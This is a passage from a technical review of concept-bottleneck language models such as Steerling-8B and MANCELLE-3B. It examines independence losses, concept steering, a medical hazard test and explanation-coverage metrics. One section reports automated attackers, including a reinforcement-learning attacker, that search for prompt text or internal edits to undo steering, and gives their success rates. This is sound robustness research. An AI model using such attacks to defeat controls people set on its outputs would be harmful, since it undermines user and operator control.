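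That point is harder to reach with an adversary than with a formula, because the classifier has to keep adapting to a layer that is changing. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes RLACE, an earlier erasure method, as the same kind of game, in which a linear predictor is trained to recover the concept and a restricted linear transformation is trained to prevent this. But an adversary can be made more powerful than the formula. A nonlinear network could learn to multiply *a* by *ac*, and training against it could then remove the hidden copy from the unknown layer.

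| Known and unknown values | Unknown side reveals the concept? | Cosine penalty | Covariance penalty | Linear adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (*c*, 0) and (0, *c*) | Fully | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it |
| (*c*, 0) and (*v*, 0), with *v* independent | No | Punishes it | No penalty | No penalty |
| *c* and *c*² − 2/3, on separate axes | Partly | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it |
| *c* and the pair (*a*, *ac*), on separate axes | Fully | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

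Belrose and colleagues define guardedness relative to a family of predictors, and note that it prevents a model from using a concept only if that family is expressive enough relative to the model. An adversary should therefore be at least as powerful as whatever part of the model takes the unknown units as input. A linear classifier is powerful enough for a linear output head. An image generator would need an adversary about as powerful as its post-concept network, and even then the adversary might fail to find the concept only because it was trained badly.

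Scaling the method to Steerling-8B's concept list would also require changing the target probabilities. Equal probabilities are the right target for equally common news categories, but in general the best uninformed guess is each concept's actual frequency. For a typical concept in Steerling-8B that is about 0.02%, so a target of 50% would be far too high.

### A concept the model fails to detect

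An unknown unit can be completely statistically independent of the known units and still depend on the concepts that the known units represent. In a set of 12 passages, for example, six are about olive growing. The known unit detects three of these six and is off for the other nine passages. An unknown unit is on for the three olive-growing passages that the known unit missed and for one of the three that it detected, and is off for the rest.

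The unknown unit is on in one of three detected passages and three of nine undetected ones. Both shares are one third, so the two units are independent, and no penalty or adversary that compares them can detect a problem. But the unknown unit is on in four of the six passages about olive growing and in no others, so turning off the known concept would leave most of the topic in place.

Steerling-8B's training encourages this. If the automatic annotator misses olive growing in a passage, the reconstruction loss subtracts nothing for it, so whatever the hidden state holds about the topic becomes part of the unknown head's target. The concept loss also trains the known unit for olive growing to stay off. The independence loss compares the unknown sum only with the known sum, which contains little or nothing about the topic in that passage.

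Labels that cover a whole passage cause a different error. In a correctly labelled passage about olive growing, training subtracts the concept's full embedding at every word, including "the". If the hidden state at "the" holds little of the concept, the remainder contains roughly *minus* the embedding, and the unknown head learns to output this negative copy. Offsetting the label in this way lowers the reconstruction loss but raises the independence loss, which penalizes the unknown head for depending on the known concepts.

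An adversary trained on labels has the same weakness. In the news dataset, an article about the sale of a football club might be labeled only as business. The classifier is then not trained to detect sport in that article, so the unknown neurons can still encode it.

Better detection would reduce the problem, but checking the known head against the annotator's labels would not reveal it. If both miss the same passages, the head scores well even though the concept still ends up in the unknown units.

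### How the loss can fall without better separation

Unlike a cosine, a covariance shrinks when one of the vectors shrinks. Multiplying the unknown sum by *s* therefore multiplies the independence loss by *s*². In the earlier example of four masked tokens with identical known and unknown values, the loss was 16/3, or about 5.3. Halving the unknown values reduces it to 4/3, or about 1.3, even though the known and unknown values are still perfectly correlated.

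Madsen and colleagues call their penalty a normalised one, but it adjusts only for the number of dimensions and tokens. In a batch of *n* masked tokens, if one treats the tokens as independent draws, the expected loss is approximately

$$v_k v_u + n\,\overline{C^2}$$

where $v_k$ and $v_u$ are the average variances of the known and unknown coordinates and $\overline{C^2}$ is the average squared covariance between them. The loss can therefore change for reasons other than separation. For two unrelated representations it averages $v_k v_u$, which depends only on their sizes. And if there is any covariance at all, a batch with more masked tokens gives a higher loss.

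Two other parts of the training limit how far shrinking can go. The reconstruction loss rewards an unknown sum that is as large as what the labelled concepts leave over, and whatever the unknown sum gives up moves into the residual. A better way to check separation would be to divide out the sizes. With Φ for the centred known sums and Ψ for the centred unknown sums, as in the loss itself, one such measure is

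$$\frac{\lVert \Psi^{\top}\Phi \rVert_F^2}{\lVert \Psi^{\top}\Psi \rVert_F\;\lVert \Phi^{\top}\Phi \rVert_F}$$

For the four tokens above, it equals 1 both before and after the halving. The published values for Steerling-8B use the unscaled loss, so we can't tell from them how much of any change comes from size.

### The independence loss in Steerling-8B

Guide Labs trained small next-token and masked-block models before the main run, and in both kinds the loss fell as training compute grew. Adding parameters lowered the loss more than adding training text did. Madsen and colleagues take this as evidence that larger models separate known from unknown concepts more cleanly. They then used the small masked-block models to predict the loss for Steerling-8B.

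| | Independence loss |
|---|---|
| Forecast from compute alone | 2.16 |
| Forecast from parameters and tokens | 0.62 |
| Highest value in pretraining (last third) | about 2.7 |
| End of pretraining | 1.91 |
| After mid-training | 1.55 |
| After instruction fine-tuning | 2.86 |

The loss of 1.55 was lower than the forecast from compute alone, but about two and a half times the forecast from parameters and tokens. Madsen and colleagues say in their summary that the loss beat its prediction, which is true only of the first forecast. The second deserves more weight because it explains 94% of the variation between the small models, compared with 75% for the first. Neither forecast is precise. The 90% interval for the lowest achievable loss runs from 0 to 3.7 in the compute-only fit and from 0 to 1.9 in the other. The comparison also mixes training recipes, because mid-training used a different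 loss function and several different settings from the small models.

The loss stayed low for most of pretraining, then unexpectedly climbed steeply in the final third. Madsen and colleagues compared the loss curve with the training schedules and attribute the rise to two changes. Heavier masking left the model with little context, and reduced teacher forcing made the output head rely more on predicted concepts and less on labels. They argue that these conditions led the two heads to encode overlapping information, an effect they had not seen in the small ablations.

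Masking seems a more convincing cause than teacher forcing. When most of a passage is hidden, the hidden state may contain little beyond the general topic, leaving both heads the same thing to encode. The probability of teacher forcing for known concepts reached its lowest value by the middle of the run, well before the rise, although the probability for the unknown sum was still falling. Mid-training then ended teacher forcing and lightened the masking on average, and the loss fell. But other settings changed at the same time, and no published run varies the two causes separately.

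Masking may also have raised the measured loss more directly. The centre of the masking schedule moved from 20% to 80% of tokens, so each batch had up to four times as many masked tokens. If Guide Labs measured the loss at the training run's current masking level, its covariance part would have grown about fourfold even if the model had not changed. Evaluating at a fixed masking level would rule out this explanation.

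For mid-training, Madsen and colleagues replaced the penalty with two terms, each at half the original weight:

$$L_{\text{indep}}(\hat{u}, \hat{k}) + L_{\text{indep}}(\varepsilon, \hat{k})$$

During pretraining, the penalty sometimes used the unknown sum's teacher-forced target, which contains everything the labelled concepts leave over. Once the unknown head always supplied its own prediction, the original penalty no longer covered the residual, so information about known concepts could collect there. The added term is meant to prevent this. It also makes shrinking the unknown sum a less effective way to lower the loss, since anything removed from that sum ends up in the residual.

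The two terms are not free to reach zero separately. By definition,

$$\hat{u} + \varepsilon = h - \hat{k}$$

so if what remains of the hidden state after subtracting the known sum still varies with that sum, the unknown head can only decide how to divide the shared part between $\hat{u}$ and ε. If the penalty could change nothing but the unknown head, as in pretraining, its lowest value would come from splitting the shared covariance evenly, which could move known information *into* the unknown concepts. The added term can remove the overlap only if it also changes the hidden state or the known sum. Madsen and colleagues describe it as pressure on the transformer's residual, which suggests that it does.

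They attribute the 19% fall in mid-training, from 1.91 to 1.55, to the new loss. That may be right, but the return to uniform masking could also have caused the fall. So could the new limit of 128 active unknown concepts per token, which may lower the loss simply by making the unknown sum smaller.

When the model was fine-tuned to follow instructions, the independence loss rose by 85%, to 2.86. This was higher than both forecasts and any value in pretraining, even though fine-tuning kept the two-term loss and the same limits on active concepts, with teacher forcing still off. Madsen and colleagues suggest that concepts appear differently in conversations, where a user's message and the reply may have quite different topics. The penalty did not keep the two representations apart when the training text changed, which matters because people would normally talk to the fine-tuned model.

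Guide Labs judges the separation by the independence loss, which training also minimises, so a measure that training does not optimise would be more informative. One could train a nonlinear classifier to recover named concepts from the unknown sum alone, using passages whose concepts people have verified, including some that the known head missed. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* includes nonlinear attackers in its evaluation of erasure methods for a similar reason. If the classifier did no better than one trained on shuffled labels, that would be much stronger evidence of separation than a low covariance.

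## Whether steering a named concept changes what is generated

Keeping a concept out of the unknown units helps with steering only if the generated text then follows the named concept. In a language model with a bottleneck, a user can steer by replacing the concept's activation in the bottleneck, for example by changing "Mediterranean cuisine" from 0.9 to 0. The user can also add the concept's direction to the hidden state in earlier layers, so that the change reaches the bottleneck as part of the hidden state. Both methods use the same concept embedding, but in Steerling-8B the residual makes them behave very differently.

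### When a change in the bottleneck cancels

Steerling-8B's output head receives $\bar{h} = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$, where ε is whatever remains of the hidden state *h* after subtracting the known and unknown sums. Suppose a user changes the activation of concept *c* from $k_c$ to $k_c'$. The known sum becomes

$$\hat{k}' = \hat{k} + (k_c' - k_c)\,K_c$$

The transformer has already computed *h* by this point, and the unknown sum depends only on *h*, so neither changes. If the code now computes the residual again, it gets

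$$\varepsilon' = h - \hat{k}' - \hat{u} = \varepsilon - (k_c' - k_c)\,K_c$$

and the output head receives

$$\bar{h}' = \hat{k}' + \hat{u} + \varepsilon' = h$$

The new residual cancels the user's change, and every logit stays the same. If the code instead keeps the old value of ε, the change survives, and the logit of token *y* shifts by exactly the amount that the concept's contribution predicts:

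$$\ell_y' - \ell_y = (k_c' - k_c)\,K_c^{\top} W_y$$

In the earlier example, the word "olive" had a logit of 3.5, of which 1.8 came from "Mediterranean cuisine", 0.75 from an unknown concept and 0.95 from the residual. Setting "Mediterranean cuisine" to 0 and keeping the residual lowers the logit to 1.7. If the code recomputes the residual, its contribution rises from 0.95 to 2.75, and the logit returns to 3.5.

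It is unclear from Guide Labs' accounts of steering how its released code handles the residual, ε. Madsen and colleagues describe changes to earlier layers and to the logits, neither of which requires a decision about ε. In *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, a post on the Guide Labs website, Nguyen (2026) describes a "bottleneck intervention" that removes a concept's contribution before it can affect the text. This is accurate only if the code keeps the old residual or discards it. The released function `steer_known` replaces activations at every position and step. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) used it in a medical test in *Interpretability without actionability* and wrote out its effect on the known sum, but not on the residual. A simple check would be to run the model once, set one inactive concept to 1, and see whether any logit changes.

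### What an earlier injection can reach

To strengthen a concept, Madsen and colleagues use the other kind of intervention. They scale the concept's embedding to length 1, which gives a direction $e_c$, and add it to the hidden state at every masked position, in every layer *l* from a chosen layer onward:

$$h_t^{(l)} \leftarrow h_t^{(l)} + \gamma\, e_c$$

The same strength γ can have a large effect for one concept and a small one for another, because their directions line up differently with the output head. The method therefore sets

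$$\gamma = \frac{\tau}{\max_y\, e_c^{\top} W_y}$$

with the same target τ for all concepts. If a direction raises its most affected word by 0.4 per unit of strength and the target is 2, then γ is 5. This calibration covers only the direct effect of adding the direction once, just before the output head. In practice the additions build up over several layers, and those layers also transform them.

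The changed hidden state, $h^*$, then enters the bottleneck, where the model computes all three parts afresh. They still add up to $h^*$, so for any token

$$\ell_y^* - \ell_y = (h^* - h)^{\top} W_y$$

no matter how the change is divided between known concepts, unknown concepts and the residual. The known unit for the injected concept might not respond at all. The residual would then carry the change, and the effect on that step's output would be the same. So an injection avoids the cancellation, but its success doesn't show that the text was produced through the named concept. To find out, one could run the model with the injection, put the unknown sum and residual back to their values from an unsteered run, and measure how much of the effect remains.

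The change spreads further during generation because each word the model chooses becomes part of the input for the positions that are still masked. Once a steered step has produced "olive", that word can change the known concepts, the unknown concepts and the residual. This also happens after an edit in the bottleneck, even though the edit doesn't change the unknown sum at first.

This kind of feedback probably helps when a user is adding a concept, since one relevant word makes others more likely, but it can make a concept harder to remove. In Nguyen's example, a user wants the model to stop discussing landlord and tenant law, but the prompt is about a landlord who won't return a deposit. The prompt brings the topic back into every hidden state, however the named unit is set.

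### Suppressing a concept without promoting other words

To suppress a concept, Madsen and colleagues inject it with negative strength and also change the logits directly. Simply subtracting the concept's effect from every word's logit raises the logits of words that point away from the concept, because the effect on those words is negative. When the team did this for "academic and commercial publishing", it promoted unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints".

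They therefore subtract only positive effects, using the function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

$$\ell_y \leftarrow \ell_y - s\,\text{ReLU}\big(e_c^{\top} W_y\big)$$

Suppose the suppression strength *s* is 1.5, and the concept's direction has an effect of 2 on "publisher" and −1 on "problem". Plain subtraction lowers "publisher" by 3 and raises "problem" by 1.5, which makes "problem" about 4.5 times as likely relative to an unaffected word. With the ReLU, "publisher" still falls by 3, but "problem" is unchanged.

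This step cannot cancel out, because it comes after the bottleneck. But its formula omits the concept's activation, so it penalises the same words by the same amount whether or not the model has detected the concept. It works more like a word filter than like removing an idea from the computation, and a text could still discuss publishing in words that the concept's direction doesn't promote. The negative injection is meant to suppress what this step misses. Guide Labs' published steering scores measure only how well the model adds a concept, so they don't show how well suppression works.

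### Steering before the model had practised it

Madsen and colleagues first tested injection on a late checkpoint from pretraining. They picked 72 concepts at random and had the model continue a fixed prompt for 128 tokens. Another language model gave each continuation two scores from 0 to 2, one for how strongly the concept was present and one for the quality of the writing. For comparison, they also put the concept's name and description into the prompt without changing the model's internals.

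The table shows these results and those from later versions of the model. The harmonic mean of the two scores is low if either score is low.

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late pretraining checkpoint, unsteered | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Late pretraining checkpoint, prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Late pretraining checkpoint, injection | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
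| Short mid-training run without steering phases, injection | 1.208 | 0.989 | 1.088 |
| Short mid-training run with steering phases, injection | 1.244 | 1.139 | 1.189 |
| Final mid-trained model, injection | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Injecting a concept clearly changes what the checkpoint writes. The average concept score rises from almost zero to 1.072, slightly higher than with prompting. However, a score of 1 on the judge's scale means that the concept is present but weak or indirect, so injection falls far short of full control.

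Prompting has the better harmonic mean because its text is much better. Steering lowers quality by only 0.136 points compared with unsteered text, though Madsen and colleagues call the loss substantial. Most of the gap between steering and prompting exists because prompting raises quality above that of unsteered text, from 1.108 to 1.588. Perhaps a prompt that names a topic gives the model something definite to write about.

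About a third of the concepts, mainly less frequent ones, never became active in the bottleneck at any injection strength. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to training, which included no injected directions, so the model had not learned to respond to them. This matters more for the explanation than for the text because, as the algebra above shows, a concept whose unit stays near zero can still affect the words through the other two parts. A user reading the list of active concepts would not see that concept.

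An earlier evaluation by Nguyen used 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. Steering raised the concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered quality from 1.633 to 1.371, for a harmonic mean of 0.997. The checkpoint's harmonic mean was close, at 1.020, but its concept score was higher and its text quality lower. The two tests used different concepts and prompts, so the similar means may be a coincidence.

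### Training the model to respond

During mid-training, Guide Labs added short phases in which the model practised being steered. Ordinary concept labels cover a whole chunk of text, which is too coarse for this purpose, because an injection acts at particular positions. The team prepared about 400 million tokens with labels for individual tokens instead. In a steering phase, training injects a concept's direction at masked positions that carry its label, and adds two losses to the usual one for restoring the text. With $\mathcal{I}$ for the set of injected positions, the respond loss is

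$$L_{\text{respond}} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{I}} \log k_{c,t}$$

The loss is small when the known unit for the injected concept is close to 1. At a single position, the loss is 2.3 for an activation of 0.1 and about 0.1 for an activation of 0.9. This loss addresses the units that had never responded.

An active unit doesn't guarantee relevant words, so the express loss works on the output. For each concept, the team collected a set $T_c$ of words that are much more frequent in chunks labelled with the concept than in the corpus as a whole. The loss rewards the model for giving these words a high total probability:

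$$L_{\text{express}} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{I}} \log \sum_{y \in T_c} p_t(y)$$

If the words typical of olive growing have a total probability of 0.2 at some position, the loss there is 1.6, and raising the total to 0.8 reduces the loss to 0.2.

Neither loss requires steering to change the output through the named unit. Training can satisfy the respond loss by making the unit detect the injection, and the express loss by changing the words through any of the three parts. The independence and reconstruction losses, which might discourage this, are off during the steering phases.

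Each of the four 90-step phases covered the token-level data once. The phases came right after a 100-step warm-up, so that the rest of mid-training could repair any harm to the model's general abilities.

Madsen and colleagues trained for 10 billion tokens with and without the steering phases. The phases raised the harmonic mean from 1.088 to 1.189 and hardly changed scores on general benchmarks. They mainly improved the quality of the model's writing under steering. The quality score rose by 0.150, while the concept score rose by 0.036. Mid-training without the steering phases raised the harmonic mean from 1.020 at the pretraining checkpoint to 1.088, which is about 40% of the total improvement.

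The final model, trained on 150 billion tokens, has a harmonic mean of 1.148, which is better than before mid-training but worse than the short run's 1.189. The effect of the steering phases may have faded, since almost all of the final run came after them. If both runs used the same four phases, these made up only about 1% of the final run, compared with about 16% of the short run. The two runs also used different data mixtures, so this explanation is uncertain.

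Averaging over samples also hides some failures. If one text expresses the concept strongly but is badly written, and another is well written but barely expresses the concept, both averages look reasonable although neither text is good. When the team computed the harmonic mean of the two scores for each sample and then averaged the results, the final model scored 0.963, up from 0.843 for the pretraining checkpoint.

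The final model's 1.148 is also slightly below the 1.156 that prompting achieved on the weaker checkpoint. The published results for the final model don't include a prompting score, which might have improved too. Later instruction fine-tuning left out the steering losses, and the results for the fine-tuned model don't include a steering score.

### The medical test

Basu and colleagues tested whether steering could correct a model's mistakes, which is harder than introducing a topic. They gave Steerling-8B 400 patient messages and asked it whether each described a hazard that needed action. A physician wrote half the messages, and the rest came from real patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Three physicians decided which messages described hazards. A program counted a reply as a warning if it contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "urgent care".

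Without steering, the model flagged 51 of the 144 hazards. The steering results concern the physician-written messages, where the model had caught 47 hazards and missed 85. For each case, the researchers selected the 20 concepts whose activations differed most between caught and missed hazards, leaving that case out of the comparison. They set these concepts to one of five values from 0 to 1 and generated the reply again. As a control, they did the same with 20 random concepts.

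| Change | Missed hazards corrected | Caught hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard-related concepts set to 0 | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Hazard-related concepts set to a high but typical value | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
| Random concepts set to 0 | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |

Setting the hazard-related concepts to 0 worked best of the five fixed values, but it still lost more correct warnings than it gained. The result did not differ significantly from that for random concepts (*p* = 0.84). Basu and colleagues conclude that the corrections came from disturbing the model in general, not from the concepts.

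The control, which set 20 random concepts to 0, suggests a different explanation. The paper reports an average concept activation of 0.000126, so this removed a combined activation of only about 0.0025. Yet the model then missed 29 of the 47 hazards it had caught and caught 26 of the 85 it had missed. Most of these reversals probably came from generating the reply a second time. The baseline replies used random sampling at temperature 1, and the paper mentions deterministic decoding only for its experiments on another model. The team fixed the random seed, but that makes two runs match only if the program resets the seed before each case.

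The reversals follow the pattern that repeated sampling would produce. After the random change, the model flagged 38% of the hazards it had caught before and 31% of those it had missed, so the original answer hardly predicted the new one. A second run without steering would have shown whether sampling explains the reversals, but the eight conditions did not include one.

The model also had little ability to recognise hazards. Across all 400 messages, it flagged 35% of the hazards and 30% of the harmless cases. Steering cannot reliably correct errors if the model's answers barely depend on the patient's condition. Basu and colleagues cite Guide Labs' release of the base model. Nguyen notes that this model was not tuned to follow instructions, which the task required.

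The intervention also differed from the one Guide Labs recommends for adding a concept. The test used `steer_known` to replace activations in the bottleneck, whereas the steering phases trained the model to respond to injections in earlier layers. If the released code recomputes the residual, the replacements could not have had any effect. The researchers chose concepts by a difference that averaged only 0.002, rather than by name, so the results provide little evidence about what happens when a person turns up a concept that clearly describes an emergency.

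They correctly give the size of the concept library as 33,732 but wrongly describe its concepts as medical. The library, which Guide Labs built from web pages, code, mathematics and academic writing, covers general topics. They also wrongly attribute a model with more than 33,000 medical concepts to Sun and colleagues, whose text generators had at most 14 concepts.

Basu and colleagues explain the failure by noting that 99.92% of activations were below 0.01, and infer that the concepts contribute almost nothing to the output. But the library is so large that the remaining 0.08% is still about 27 concepts per case, and a person writing about chest pain doesn't need the other 33,000. Low activations don't prevent steering either, since a user can set a unit with a low activation to 1.

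Whatever the reason it failed, relying on this procedure to catch medical errors would not have made anyone safer. On another model, Qwen 2.5 7B, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal vectors distinguished hazards from harmless cases almost perfectly (AUC 0.982). The best steering method on that model added a direction computed from caught and missed hazards. At high strength, it corrected 19 of 79 misses but lost 4 of 65 correct warnings. Steering can therefore sometimes correct errors without a concept bottleneck, though most of the misses remained.

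### A control channel from the start of training

A tiny part of Steerling-8B's training included steering. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) made steering part of pretraining itself. Its 3-billion-parameter model, MANCELLE-3B, has a separate input for control signals and learns to predict text using those signals.

The control signals use 844 units drawn from a sparse autoencoder rather than a list of human labels. The team took 65,536 features of an autoencoder trained on Google's Gemma 3 4B, discarded those that were uninterpretable, too rare or too common, merged similar ones, and kept the groups that best covered the training text. Each unit has a description in words. For each stretch of about 256 tokens, the control signal marks some units as present and some as absent, and leaves the rest unspecified.

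An encoder reads the signal, and the part of the model that writes the text can consult the encoder's output. No information flows back from the text to the encoder. To see the purpose of this, suppose training text comes from either Wikipedia or Reddit. An ordinary model has to guess the source from the text so far and weight its predictions accordingly:

$$P(\text{word}) = P(\text{Reddit})\,P(\text{word on Reddit}) + P(\text{Wikipedia})\,P(\text{word on Wikipedia})$$

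If the text so far is 90% likely to be from Reddit, and "lol" has a probability of 0.02 on Reddit and 0.0001 on Wikipedia, the model gives "lol" a probability of about 0.018. The prompt can change the model's guess about the source. A model that receives "Wikipedia" as a separate input can use 0.0001 directly.

Training has to make the model use this input, which it would ignore if the preceding text contained the same information. In the notation of information theory, with *Y* for the upcoming text, *C* for the preceding text and *F* for the signal, the possible gain from reading the signal is

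$$H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid C, F) = I(Y; F \mid C)$$

The team increased this gain by splicing documents together, so that the preceding text was often little help in predicting what came next. Nobody supplies a signal during ordinary generation, so the model also learns to predict the units for the next stretch of text and feeds them to its own encoder. A user steers the model by blending another signal with that prediction.

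Castillo and colleagues compared MANCELLE-3B with Pythia-2.8B, an open model of similar size that they fine-tuned on much of the same conversation data. They steered Pythia with prompts, with two kinds of added direction, and with a separate small fine-tuning for each concept. MANCELLE-3B expressed the requested concepts more strongly than Pythia did under any of these four methods. One kind of added direction came close, but only at strengths that made the text incoherent. They also compared MANCELLE-3B with two newer 3-billion-parameter models steered by prompts. It expressed the concepts about as strongly as they did, but its overall quality was lower, and it was trained on less than 5% as much text.

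MANCELLE-3B's advantage over prompting was larger when an attacker tried to undo the steering. In one test, an automated attacker searched for text that would remove the concept when added to the prompt. MANCELLE-3B kept 92% of its concept score, while prompting kept 26% on one of the newer models and 19% on the other. The advantage disappeared when an attacker could write directly into the model's internal vectors.

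The team also trained a version of Pythia on steered conversations in which the desired concept appeared in the prompt, so the model was trained to respond to steering but had no separate channel for it. This model expressed concepts more strongly than MANCELLE-3B and kept 85% of its score against the first attacker, not far behind MANCELLE-3B. But a more persistent attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, broke 21 of 47 concepts in this model and only 2 of 37 in MANCELLE-3B.

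MANCELLE-3B scored slightly below the fine-tuned Pythia on general benchmarks, for example 35.0% against 38.6% on MMLU. Castillo and colleagues attribute this to repeating their training text almost ten times because labelling it was expensive. A version with 412 million parameters was easier to steer than an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data. Under attack, its concept score stayed at or above 1.25, while the ordinary model scored at most 0.83.

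### Separate channels or training on interventions?

MANCELLE-3B separates the control signal from the text, whereas concept bottlenecks try to separate known concepts from unknown ones. Both separations are meant to stop a second source of the same information from overriding the user's control, so the results are worth comparing.

When the edit is made in the bottleneck itself, separating the concepts from the residual channel can be enough to make steering work. The fine-tuned Llama3-8B models were never trained with interventions, yet adding the adversarial loss raised steering success on encyclopedia entries from 21% to 76%. Training with interventions can also help in such designs, but by varying amounts. In the image generators of Kulkarni and colleagues, losses that simulate an intervention during training tripled the success rate when concept labels were poor but barely changed it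 when they were good.

Steerling-8B had a separation penalty throughout pretraining, but a third of the tested concepts still didn't respond to injection. Steering practice then improved the combined score by about 9%. These results don't show how much the penalty contributed to steering, because every published score for the model comes from injection in earlier layers. An injection there can also act through the unknown concepts and the residual, so it would work to some extent even if the channels were thoroughly mixed. Measuring the penalty's contribution would require editing the bottleneck while holding the residual fixed.

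The comparison with the specially trained Pythia suggests that practice accounts for most of the strength of steering, while a separate channel accounts for more of its resistance to contrary text. But Pythia's practice came only after pretraining and used far less text than MANCELLE-3B's, so the difference in resistance might also come from the amount or timing of the practice.

None of these studies varies the separation penalty and steering practice independently. That would take four versions of one model, one with both, one with neither, and one with each alone, all tested with both kinds of intervention. This would be affordable at 1.5 billion parameters, the size Guide Labs already uses for its ablations.

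## Whether the concept explanation accounts for the output

A user who doesn't want to steer the text may still want to know why the model wrote it. For each passage Steerling-8B generates, it can rank the concepts that contributed most. Madsen and colleagues calculate the contribution of known concept *i* by adding up its effect on the logit of every token in the passage:

$$\Gamma_i = \sum_{t} k_{i,t}\, K_i^{\top} W_{y_t}$$

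Here $y_t$ is the token the model generated at position *t*. If "Mediterranean cuisine" adds 1.8 to the logit of "olive", 1.2 to that of "oil" and −0.5 to that of "the", its total for the three words is 2.5. Unknown concepts and the residual get totals in the same way. Positive and negative effects can cancel, so a concept that strongly raised one word's logit and lowered another's may not appear near the top of the list.

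### Five conditions for an explanation

Madsen and colleagues define a concept as a variable in the model paired with a description for people, which consists of a label, a sentence and some characteristic words. They call a model inherently interpretable if it meets five conditions.

| Condition | Requirement | How to establish it for Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The concept variables take part in computing the output | From the architecture |
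| Agreement | The contributions predict how logits change after an intervention | By algebra, if the rest of the bottleneck stays fixed |
| Validity | Training prepared the model for that kind of intervention | From the training procedure |
| Interpretation | The description accurately states what the variable encodes | By measurement |
| Coverage | The concepts account for at least a chosen share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest | By measurement |

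Agreement means that the observed change in a logit differs from the predicted one by no more than a tolerance ξ:

$$|\Delta \ell_y - \hat{\Delta}\ell_y| \le \xi$$

Madsen and colleagues say that an additive bottleneck achieves ξ = 0. When the bottleneck is edited, this holds only if the code keeps the residual computed before the edit, because recomputing it cancels the edit.

Even a concept module with random embeddings would satisfy nativeness and agreement, so these conditions don't show that the concepts mean anything or that the model depends on them.

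The validity requirement is partly met. Training constantly replaced words with masks, so removing a word from the input resembles what happened in training. For concepts, Madsen and colleagues require edits to stay within the range of values that training covered. Teacher forcing gave the output head labelled values, and dropout on the known head, at a rate of 0.1, presumably trained it to handle missing contributions. But neither pretraining nor the later steering phases included anything like switching on "olive growing" in a passage about tax law. The steering phases injected a concept only where the text already expressed it.

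### How much of a logit comes from concepts

To measure coverage, Madsen and colleagues use concept contribution, the share of absolute logit magnitude that comes from the known and unknown sums. With $s_k$, $s_u$ and $s_\varepsilon$ for the known, unknown and residual terms of a token's logit, it is

$$\frac{|s_k| + |s_u|}{|s_k| + |s_u| + |s_\varepsilon|}$$

This value is averaged over predictions on held-out text. During pretraining, it dipped slightly and then rose from 0.62 to 0.85. It reached 0.876 after mid-training, which raised the dropout rate on the residual, and 0.893 after instruction fine-tuning. At 0.876, the known and unknown terms together are typically about seven times as large as the residual.

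A high concept contribution does not guarantee that the concepts account for the logit, because the formula ignores signs. Suppose the known concepts contribute +10 to a word's logit, the unknown concepts −9 and the residual +1. The concept contribution is 19/20, or 0.95, but the logit is 2, and the residual supplies half of it.

Random embeddings can also score surprisingly well. Suppose a logit is 2 and large random embeddings produce a known term of 60 and an unknown term of 40. The residual must then be −98, so the concept contribution is 100/198, or about 0.51. With terms of 60 and −40, the residual is −18 and the concept contribution rises to 0.85. If the two terms are independent, follow the same normal distribution centered at zero, and are much larger than the logit, the average is about 0.61, so the baseline for judging the metric is well above zero. The value of 0.62 early in pretraining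 is close to this average, perhaps by coincidence, but 0.876 is clearly higher.

Part of the rise in concept contribution could still come from known and unknown terms that offset each other. The independence loss grows when the two sums vary together in either direction. It rose along with concept contribution late in pretraining and again during instruction fine-tuning. In mid-training, however, it fell while concept contribution rose, so cancellation probably isn't the whole explanation. Publishing the signed terms would show whether cancellation contributes to the rise.

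The formula also looks at one word at a time, whereas the model's choice depends on differences between words. Suppose the concepts add 9 to both "olive" and "the", and the residual adds 1 to "olive" and −1 to "the". Concept contribution is 0.9 for each word. But the concepts don't favour either, and the residual alone makes "olive" about seven times as likely as "the". A better measure would compare the chosen word *y* with a strong alternative *y′* and report the signed parts of

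$$\ell_y - \ell_{y'} = (\hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon)^{\top}(W_y - W_{y'})$$

Guide Labs removed the residual from the finished model and found little effect on several benchmarks. This is a more direct test than the metric of whether the model relies on the residual, so it is better evidence of coverage. However, it doesn't show how much of the remaining computation depends on named concepts.

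For the small masked-block models of Madsen and colleagues, a fit on parameters and training tokens explains 88% of the variation in concept contribution and levels off at 0.864 (90% interval 0.852 to 0.882). Their fit on compute alone has a limit of 1.0, in line with their statement that concept contribution rises towards 1 with scale, but it explains only 50% of the variation. Steerling-8B is already at the 0.864 level, so larger models of the same design may not improve much. The 256 shared directions for unknown concepts could be one reason, since full-size embeddings raised concept contribution in the ablations. The limit for next-token models is less certain, with an estimate of 0.90 and an interval that extends to 1.

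### The missing split between known and unknown

Concept contribution counts known and unknown concepts together. A model could score 0.9 with almost all of that coming from unknown concepts, and an exact sum would then explain little in terms people had defined. The tables in the technical report give only the combined value. Anyone with the released weights could calculate the two shares separately by putting only the known or only the unknown term in the numerator.

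There are two reasons to expect unknown concepts to contribute a large share of the output. Nearly all the known concepts describe topics, which can't determine grammar or word order, and each prediction can use up to 128 unknown concepts but only 32 known ones. However, a few strong known concepts could outweigh many weak unknown ones.

The share of the output that known concepts explain may also vary by type of word. In a passage about Mediterranean cuisine, a known concept can do much to explain "olive" but very little to explain "the". An average over all words would hide this difference, so reporting the share separately for nouns, function words, numbers and code would help.

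### Names given after training

The unknown concepts' share would matter less if they also had reliable names. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes a method for naming them that multiplies a concept's embedding by the output head's vector for each token and lists the highest-scoring tokens. If the list began with "colour", "favour" and "centre", the concept would be given a name such as "British spelling".

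The company reports thousands of new concepts, including British spelling, words meaning "you" in six languages, spelled-out numbers as distinct from digits, typing errors and broken Unicode characters. Several of these are good examples of what an unknown channel can add, because they concern the form of the text, which the mostly topical concept library hardly covers.

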